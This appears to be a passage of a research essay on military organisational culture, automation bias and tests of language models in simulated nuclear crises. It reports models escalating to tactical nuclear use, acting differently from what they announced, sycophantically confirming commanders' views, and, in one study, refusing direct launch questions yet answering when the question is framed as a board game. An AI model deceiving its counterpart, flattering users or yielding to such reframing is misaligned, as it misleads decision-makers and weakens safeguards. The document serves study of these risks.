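Strategic culture does not explain the American and Russian postures well. Snyder argued in 1977 that the two countries had very different strategic cultures, yet each has slightly fewer than 800 strategic launchers, by the Arms Control Association's count, faces the other's submarines, and keeps the option of launching before enemy warheads land. Britain and France, with about 96 launchers between them, both rely on submarines that can survive an attack. China's posture has changed within a couple of decades, which is faster than culture usually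 changes. Outsiders used to assume that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but it now has loaded silos, warning satellites and practice in rapid launches. India, which has a different tradition, appears to be moving in the same direction.

Geography matters most in South Asia, where two neighbours would have very little warning of an attack, whatever their officers believed. Distance also protects a state less when a rival puts weapons close to it, so American bases in the Pacific reduce China's advantage.

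Culture and institutions explain more than forces do about which mistakes people discuss. Britain and France have similar forces, but France's tradition of debate has kept AI out of its nuclear writing, while a British parliamentary committee took up the subject. The size and location of China's missiles do not obviously explain its concern for party rule. It is harder to say whether China's preoccupation with missed attacks comes from its forces or from its culture and institutions. With about 600 warheads against some 3,700 American ones, China would lose a larger share of its deterrent for every missile destroyed in its silo. But American officers also have a long history of false alarms to learn from, and China has no comparable public record.

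Culture also partly shapes a state's nuclear forces. China could probably have afforded a larger arsenal long before it built one, and its leaders' ideas about how many weapons were enough helped create the vulnerability that now makes them want faster warning. A comparison of seven states at one moment cannot fully separate the effects of culture from those of forces. The next few years may help, because the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If vulnerability is the main reason Chinese engineers worry about missed attacks, that worry should ease as more of China's weapons become able to survive a first strike. If the worry persists, habit and culture will become more plausible explanations.

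## How military organisations weigh machine advice

Doctrine and forces explain much of what a government wants from a warning tool, but they do not explain what an officer does when its output looks wrong. That depends partly on organisational culture, the working assumptions that members of an institution share about who decides, who may object and what counts as good evidence. A whole national security community shares a strategic culture, which concerns force, threat and the enemy. A country's air force and navy can agree about the enemy and still differ over whether a junior officer may tell a senior one that the computer is wrong.

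In *Imagining War* (1997), the political scientist Elizabeth Kier asks why the French army planned for a defensive war in the 1930s. Politicians had cut conscription to one year in 1928, and French officers were convinced that soldiers with so little training could only hold prepared positions. Kier argues that this belief, rather than short service by itself, ruled out an offensive doctrine.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compared how Britain and Germany restrained their use of submarines, bombing and poison gas in the Second World War. The limits on attacking merchant ships and cities collapsed, but neither side used gas against the other in battle. Legro found that the habits of the armed services predicted this pattern better than the balance of forces or the strength of international rules. For example, the German navy had prepared for submarine raids on shipping, while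 neither army much liked gas.

Both authors found that armed services fit new facts into routines they already have, and that services of the same state can do so differently, though neither author was writing about software. A phrase like "the American view of AI" may therefore hide a large difference between a missile-warning squadron and an infantry division.

### Four habits that change how officers use an output

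One such habit is allowing or discouraging objections from subordinates. In an invented example, a tool makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and an analyst notices the fault in 12 of the 20. If analysts at a headquarters voice nine in ten of their doubts, about nine wrong recommendations go unchallenged. If they voice only one in ten, about 19 do. When no one objects at the first headquarters, the commander has some evidence that the recommendation is sound. At the second, silence is almost as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right, so it should not reassure anyone.

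Organisations also differ in how much initiative they delegate. An officer who may depart from the plan to achieve its purpose can treat a tool's ranked list as one suggestion among several. Officers who are used to waiting for instructions may treat a list from headquarters as an order. But delegation also carries a risk that 50 junior officers using the same faulty tool will all act on its advice before anyone senior sees the pattern.

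How an organisation punishes errors can matter more than what its members believe about the machine. Suppose an officer who wrongly overrides the tool can expect nine times as much blame as one who wrongly follows it. To protect a career, that officer should override the tool only when at least 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. If wrongly following the tool brings nine times as much blame instead, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Two officers with the same training and the same opinion of the software could therefore appear to an outside observer to differ, one trusting the machine and the other ignoring it.

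Training determines who knows how the tool fails. Operators who have watched it mislabel decoys in exercises have some idea of its false-alarm rate. A general who sees only the finished briefing has to guess or trust the operators' word.

### Command culture in the US armed forces

Under mission command, the US Army's preferred approach, a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The army's 2019 doctrine lists disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk among the principles of mission command. According to Air University's *Officer and Enlisted Quality Comparison in the US and PLA*, a junior officer may take a different path from the one a senior commander would have chosen, as long as the outcome is the same. Units that have not practised this in peacetime tend to fail when communications break down in combat.

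In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that the US military look for uses of AI that take advantage of mission command, along with mass, deception and cyber resilience. But AI could also undermine mission command, since a general who can see every vehicle on one map may be tempted to direct each of them.

Mission command largely does not apply to nuclear use, where launch crews carry out authenticated orders without deciding how to do so. American habits of objection and initiative therefore matter mainly in the earlier stages, when officers judge a warning and write the assessment. In 1983, for instance, the air force intelligence chief Leonard Perroots advised against responding to a Soviet alert, and his advice prevailed.

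In August 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, a preliminary assessment by the agency had contradicted President Trump's account of the damage from American strikes in Iran. Officials cited a loss of confidence and did not publicly link the dismissal to the assessment, but other analysts could easily conclude that reporting unwelcome evidence might put their jobs at risk.

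The American forces are training more of their people to work with AI, but the depth of that training varies widely. The military academy at West Point teaches all its cadets to use AI tools, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". In May 2026 the Marine Corps ordered every Marine to complete a 45-minute online course by the end of the year.

### Command culture in the People's Liberation Army

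Kania (2025) notes that the PLA's theories of command have drawn on lessons from the United States and other NATO members, and that it now regards AI in command decisions as a chance to challenge their dominance. But the PLA has its own command structure, in which a political commissar shares responsibility for a unit with the commander, and a Communist Party committee takes the major decisions. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, contrasts the PLA's top-down decisions and filtered intelligence with the more decentralised command of Western forces.

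The PLA is also unusually harsh about its own officers. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, collects the slogans the PLA uses to criticise them. The most important is the "Five Incapables" of 2015, according to which some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. An officer needs these abilities to question a recommendation or to use initiative when a plan fails. By the end of 2018, the slogan had appeared in 163 articles in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper.

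Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, argues that this criticism is not meant to mislead foreigners. Units study it in compulsory sessions, it appears mainly in Chinese, and none of these general assessments has appeared in the white papers China publishes for foreign readers. The PLA designed 17 large exercises in 2016 to correct the Five Incapables. Still, a slogan about weak commanders also helps justify more training and tighter supervision, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how weak the commanders are.

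Blasko cites a battalion commander whose unit had China's newest tanks but lost an exercise in 2018. The commander explained that his troops had studied the older models and did not fully understand the new ones. Officers could have the same trouble with decision-support software, and their misunderstanding would be harder to notice.

Leaders who doubt their commanders have a reason to want AI decision-support tools. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests that the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for AI in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. In other work, they suggest that China's leaders may use decision-support tools to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that leaders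 troubled by corruption could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. It also lists political risk, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data as obstacles.

The PLA's public position is that AI should not replace human commanders. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on a *PLA Daily* article in favour of an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". According to the article, software works within preset limits and lacks the originality to exploit an enemy's mistakes. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for statements that a human commander has the last word. Lim found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same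 period, so the statements increased about as fast as the coverage.

The articles defend commanders by saying that only a human can bear responsibility for war, and rarely on the ground that commanders represent the party. By Lim's count, such operational language outnumbers the language of party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional and political arguments overlap in the PLA and a keyword search measures phrases, not beliefs. Articles in an official newspaper also cannot show what officers think privately.

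### Fear and the data that feed the tools

President Xi Jinping has meanwhile removed many of the commanders the newspaper calls irreplaceable. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Zhang had been one of the PLA's frank critics, warning in 2009 that a force without recent combat was falling further behind foreign armies every day.

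Lim argues that such purges can damage decision-support tools as well as commanders. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a reason to report that a unit is ready when it is not, and a planning tool will then treat the false report as fact. Soviet intelligence stations similarly sent alarming reports to Moscow because headquarters rewarded them. China's leaders evidently know about the problem, since the commission's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, forbid "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

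The damage would vary by tool. Software that classifies satellite detections relies little on human reports, so fear in the ranks should hardly affect it. A tool that advises which missile brigades could retaliate depends on what those brigades report about themselves. If they exaggerate, the tool could present an inflated figure to two decimal places, and an inexperienced commander would have little basis for doubting it.

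Lim found some 340 articles in the *PLA Daily* on AI and the quality of its data, and another group on falsified reports, but none that linked pressure on officers to the data that military AI would learn from. Editors may have judged the link too dangerous to print, or writers may not have seen it. Either way, the PLA cannot use its main newspaper to work out a remedy.

### Chinese doubts about the machines

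Chinese military writers do worry openly about other faults. In June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned of AI "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper was concerned such models would confirm commanders' prejudices, hide alternatives and enclose commanders in "information cocoons". The concern is astute because the military hierarchy already discourages objection, and a sycophantic model would give commanders still more agreement.

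Two months earlier, the same newspaper had urged the PLA to adopt AI faster and called the technology's advance "inevitable", Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. An organisation can badly want a tool and still distrust it, and many of the doubts read as demands for a better tool.

The doubts also vary with the writer's job. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA links. It finds concern about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI, but little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control. Yuan, who concentrates on specialists in nuclear strategy, does find those worries, including errors nobody can explain, rushed decisions and escalation based on data an enemy has corrupted.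 An American official who read only the journals on conventional targeting would think the Chinese are more complacent about nuclear risks than their strategists are.

Chinese officers might rely too heavily on a tool because they have little combat experience and fear blame, or they might ignore it because official doctrine reserves judgement for the commander. Articles and procurement notices cannot show which is more likely. Experiments could, but the available ones have not included Chinese officers.

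### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led the user to doubt it. Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In both cases the user assigns the output the wrong likelihood ratio, too high in automation bias and too low in algorithm aversion. Neither term applies to simply agreeing or disagreeing with a machine, because either response may be correct.

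In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both faulty identification by the machine and human failure, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Because this was the organisation's practice, replacing one operator with a more sceptical one might not have prevented the accidents.

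In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and the US Navy disciplined nobody for it. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members believed it was descending towards them.

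Automation bias can take the form of an error of commission, in which the user acts on a wrong output, or an error of omission, in which the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission are a particular danger in early warning, where an officer may take an empty screen as proof that nothing is coming. Better software does not necessarily reduce these errors. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped checking.

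### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study is the largest test of these ideas in a military setting. They recruited about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, each lasting seven or ten seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, most received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the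 advice was right.

Overall, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. How often they deferred to an AI depended on how much they already knew about the technology, but the relationship was not linear.

| Background in AI | Switched at lowest level | Switched at peak | Switched at highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (from news, friends and other exposure) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
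| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate it. In their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too readily, and experts see its limits. If that is right, a 45-minute course could make some recruits more likely to trust AI too readily, instead of less. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what a course would do.

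The fall at the top is also uncertain because it rests on relatively few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not in itself an error. The strongest sign that knowledge improves judgement comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Their accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

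Confidence also affected how often people followed AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after receiving AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The best performers also considered how well the algorithm had been tested, following a well-tested one about 20 per cent of the time and one still in testing 16 per cent. People with little general trust in AI mostly ignored that information. Commanders who already distrust machines may therefore give little weight to evidence that a particular system passed its tests.

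Participants followed a fully trained human more often than a fully tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. The study's main statistical model explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in switching, so these averages are a weak guide to how any one person will respond.

The study is much less informative about countries. Its models give each country its own baseline, so the estimates compare participants with others from the same country. This keeps national differences in average switching from being mistaken for an effect of knowledge. But the preprint does not report the national results, and the models treat the effect of knowledge as the same in every country. The study links experience and confidence to different uses of AI advice, but it does not show whether Chinese participants trusted the algorithm more than Americans did.

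### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 finished the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
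|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Countries | United States | nine, including the United States |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Background in AI (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In the easy rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

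Cadets also took into account whether the adviser had been fully tested. They switched after 8.5 per cent of the advice from a fully tested source and 4.6 per cent of the advice from one still in testing. Whether the source was a human or a machine made hardly any difference. The young civilians barely reacted to either factor. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers, and on balance they rejected the idea that AI is more accurate than people.

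The finding on algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues expected military training to reduce aversion, but the two groups they compared had almost identical rates of 44 and 45 per cent. Each cadet had five easy rounds, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 rounds in total. The published comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. The coding appears to count every failure to switch as aversion, even in these rounds. The true rate is therefore probably much lower, and the two groups may differ after all. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

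The comparison also cannot show that military training made the difference. All the cadets studied at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. West Point also selects its students, who have a professional reason to take an aircraft-recognition test seriously. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training in AI explains the result, but once they controlled for being a cadet, a person's measured background in AI no longer predicted whether they would follow wrong advice. Selection, motivation or military habit may have protected the cadets from bad advice as much as any course on AI.

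### Advisers in a simulated nuclear crisis

Advising a head of government is very different from identifying an aircraft in ten seconds. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, came closer to simulating it with a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their decisions in an imaginary crisis. Wehsener and colleagues report that the players acted as national security advisers in a confrontation among four fictional countries. In successive rounds they had to deal with AI that fused data, supported decisions, came under enemy attack and chose targets.

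The players had more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine sources. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of this gap and call for further study. Some players argued that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence, which, if true, would explain some of the gap.

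Technical experts and policy specialists distrusted the tools for different reasons. AI researchers asked whether the tools were realistic, how their makers had tested them and where the data came from. Policy specialists tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand. The two groups also used "explainability" differently. The researchers meant a property that engineers build into a model, while the policy specialists often meant that an expert could explain the result to them. In a crisis, a leader who hears that a tool is "explainable" might expect an explanation that nobody present can give.

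Trust also depended on the tool's purpose. Players mostly accepted a fictional program for reducing casualties but argued over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some would leave a system they doubted running during a crisis to see how well it performed, without relying on its advice. Ignoring the advice may be difficult, because an adviser cannot easily forget having seen an 80 per cent risk of attack on a screen.

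The exercise and the survey experiments differed in participants and task, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Survey participants often followed an algorithm when they were unsure of themselves and the task was small. The players in the exercise were experts facing nuclear war, and they had time to argue. Pogrebna and Paul's crisis workshop, in which participants trusted AI when it agreed with them, suggests that one person can show both tendencies within an hour. Neither the exercise nor the workshop can show how common these tendencies are.

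### From cadets to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for studying the public. One is that earlier research found that ordinary people often have preferences similar to those of elites. A better one is that relatively junior personnel would do a task like aircraft identification anyway. The people who first judge a track on a screen in a nuclear warning system are also fairly junior, and an error they let through can reach the President as part of a confident assessment. The West Point results therefore have some bearing on the start of the warning chain, where many decisions are quick and sensors can soon confirm or refute them.

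Surveys have much less bearing on how generals and heads of government weigh machine advice. These leaders decide in groups, face consequences that no survey can imitate and may never learn whether the advice was right. Today's generals also trained long before West Point taught AI. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment on automated nuclear threats gives another reason not to treat the public as a stand-in for leaders. Automation raised the British public's estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear strike but hardly changed those of Members of Parliament, although the MPs read milder wording.

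Tests of individuals also leave out the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, personnel whose own trust is well calibrated may still produce a bad decision. They propose experiments with teams, which could show whether a junior member speaks up when the software and the senior officer agree. They would also like to test non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career personnel.

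The largest gap in the evidence concerns China and Russia, the countries American planners most want to understand. Kahn and colleagues describe their study of one class of American cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Chinese and Russian participants in these experiments were about 2,000 urban civilians polled in 2022. Outsiders have newspaper articles, slogans and procurement requests to go on for PLA officers, and even less for Russian officers. Comparing American test scores with Chinese editorials can easily make the Americans look careful and the Chinese anxious, but the difference may come from the kind of evidence each military lets outsiders see.

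## Whether AI models carry national assumptions into their advice

The differences described so far are in the people and institutions that read a tool's output, but the output may differ too. If an American officer and a Chinese officer each ask a large language model to assess the same crisis, they will probably use models from different companies, which trained them on different text and gave them different rules. If those models also reflected each country's view of the other, the two officers could receive conflicting advice about the same facts.

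Experiments strongly support the claim that AI models differ from one another, and there is good evidence that they advise some countries differently from others. But there is almost no evidence that their crisis advice matches the national strategy of their makers' countries, so that an American model would advise like an American strategist and a Chinese model like a Chinese one.

### How assumptions enter a model

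A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, so it most easily reproduces claims that appear often in that text. Governments can influence the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues found media coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training data. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

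Developers then refine the model with human feedback, training it to give the kind of answers that raters prefer. Raters who dislike aggressive answers could make a model cautious in every crisis, including one where caution is a mistake. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suspects that this explains the restraint OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often showed in his simulations, but admits that nobody outside the company can prove it.

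Developers also set rules about what a model may help with. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused a direct question about launching nuclear weapons but answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. A staff may therefore get either no advice or a recommendation to launch, depending on how it words the question.

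The language of the prompt can also affect a model's answers. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in these descriptions varied with the region a model came from, and a single model's judgements could change with the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more biased answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what its training text would suggest. The paper raises the possibility that the model was deliberately tuned for foreign readers but calls this speculative.

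Finally, an armed force that uses a model adds its own documents and instructions, which can affect the model's answers more than its country of origin does. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) told Russian, Chinese and American models to answer as a Chinese patriot. When the test was in French, the models preferred China's version of its historical disputes with Britain in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. Military instructions are usually secret, and the experiments below used publicly available models without them.

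### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight simulated nations, all run by language models, chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Simulations began either at peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated at first, without a predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. It also reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

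Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 in Rivera's study.

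In Payne's much longer simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action at the same time as the rival. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more drastic one, and the rival could not tell that this had happened.

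| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Turns on which it did what it had announced | over 70% | over 70% | 50% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

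GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it held back and lost every game against the other models, but when it faced defeat on a known turn, it escalated steeply and usually won. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the program's accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed, and 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

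The simulation is good evidence that models differ, but it cannot show that the differences are national, because all three models are American. Each model also played both sides, one loosely based on the United States around 1960 and the other on the Soviet Union, and kept its own style in both roles.

### The same question asked five times

A single game cannot show whether a model's choice reflects a consistent tendency or chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models repeatedly on 151 scenarios written by experts. Of these, 76 concerned escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Four American and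 four Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

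| Model | Developer's country | Nuclear-option rate | When advising the US | When advising China | When advising North Korea | Prompts with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | China | 23% | 13% | 20% | 55% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 20% | 13% | 19% | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 16% | 12% | 14% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 15% | 10% | 12% | 30% | 47% |
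| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 13% | 10% | 9% | 33% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 10% | 6% | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 8% | 6% | 6% | 20% | 49% |

Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, because almost every answer was against it. A model's answers on one subject were also a poor predictor of its answers on another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

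The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a tool recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, two officers who each ask it once will get different kinds of advice 48 per cent of the time. If they serve rival governments, each may look for a strategic reason behind a difference that came from chance.

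One version of the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by about 8 percentage points and those of GPT and GLM by about 4, but made no significant difference to the others. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so their results show how the models compare but not whether the rates are too high.

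### Advice to one country and advice to another

The benchmark gives clear evidence that models treat countries differently, because it changed the countries' names but kept the scenarios the same. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 for Pakistan, 17 each for Russia and France, 14 for Britain, 12 for China, 11 each for India and Israel, and 10 for the United States.

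An earlier study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It tested seven models from 2024 on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. In scenarios with a simple choice of whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The United States therefore received some of the most warlike advice in this study, although its advice in the other study relied least on nuclear weapons. The two results may be compatible, since a state with strong conventional forces has less need to threaten nuclear war, but the models also changed between the studies.

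When AI models advise countries differently, they may be reflecting real differences in policy rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a tool that ignored this would be a poor guide to Pakistani policy. In the 2026 benchmark, models recommended the most forceful action against another state's nuclear programme in 22 per cent of answers when advising Israel and 4 per cent when advising China. This gap may reflect Israel's past bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria. The benchmark has no agreed right answers, so it cannot show whether such gaps come from knowledge of how states behave or from prejudice about them.

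Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, instead compared four models, including the Chinese Qwen3-30B, with a historical record, using 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one test, the models voted as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared these votes with the real ones. Across the five tests, the models placed China and Russia closer to opposition than the record justified, and Britain, France and the United States closer to support.

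One of the five tests is less convincing. Choi and colleagues told the models, falsely, that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked who had probably cast it. The answers concentrated on Russia, and the researchers count this as bias because nobody had vetoed the resolution. But Russia has a long record of vetoes, so anyone who accepted the false premise could reasonably have named it.

### Do models follow their makers' governments?

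If models shared their governments' strategic outlook, the Chinese ones should resemble each other and differ from the American ones. In the nuclear benchmark, the four Chinese models have a higher average nuclear-option rate than the other four, at 17 per cent against 12. However, ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, has the lowest rate of all eight. Chance could easily explain the gap between the averages, since 8 of the 35 ways to divide the models into two groups of four produce one at least as large.

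National origin explains the arms-control answers even less well. GLM (Chinese) and Gemini (American) declined to cooperate most often, while ERNIE (Chinese) and GPT (American) cooperated most often. Jensen and colleagues chose not to group their results by developer's country, because models from different countries also differ in size, release date and safety training. Size alone may matter a great deal. In the 2025 study, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, both made by the American company Meta, recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one in scenarios with three options.

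China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first provides another check, though a rougher one, because a nuclear threat does not itself break the pledge. A model that had absorbed the pledge as its own assumption might be especially unlikely to recommend nuclear options to China. All four Chinese models and three of the four American models recommended them to China slightly or considerably more often than to the United States. Some answers mentioned the pledge when the model was advising China, which suggests that models have learned the policy and apply it to the state they are advising.

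*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested the most models, though not on crises. It sent 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, then swapped the nationalities in the requests. Both the American and the Chinese models were slightly more willing to help when the United States or an ally would lose power.

Simulated UN votes support the same conclusion. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models voted as General Assembly delegates on 5,602 past questions, and the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, tended to disagree with China's real votes. In a simulated Taiwan crisis in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Qwen, playing the United States, opened with military exercises alongside American allies. The French model Mistral did the same, while Claude and Gemini sent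 ships through the Taiwan Strait. Qwen's opening move does not suggest a Chinese style either, though a single move is weak evidence.

The evidence for national influence comes from the political opinions in models' output about public figures, the Chinese government and Taiwan's status. These opinions could still matter in a crisis. A blockade of Taiwan looks like a police measure in a summary that treats the island as a Chinese province, but like an attack on a neighbour in one that treats it as a separate state. A model could therefore influence a decision without recommending anything, though nobody has yet tested whether such wording changes what officers decide.

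### One decision in four languages

Touchent asked whether language alone can change a model's advice on nuclear use. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear power, on the last move of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians or ethics. Alpha was losing, level or far ahead, depending on the scenario, and each model answered 30 times per scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

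The scenario in which Alpha was already winning is the most revealing, because a nuclear strike was unnecessary. The table shows the share of answers that recommended one anyway, for five of the nine models.

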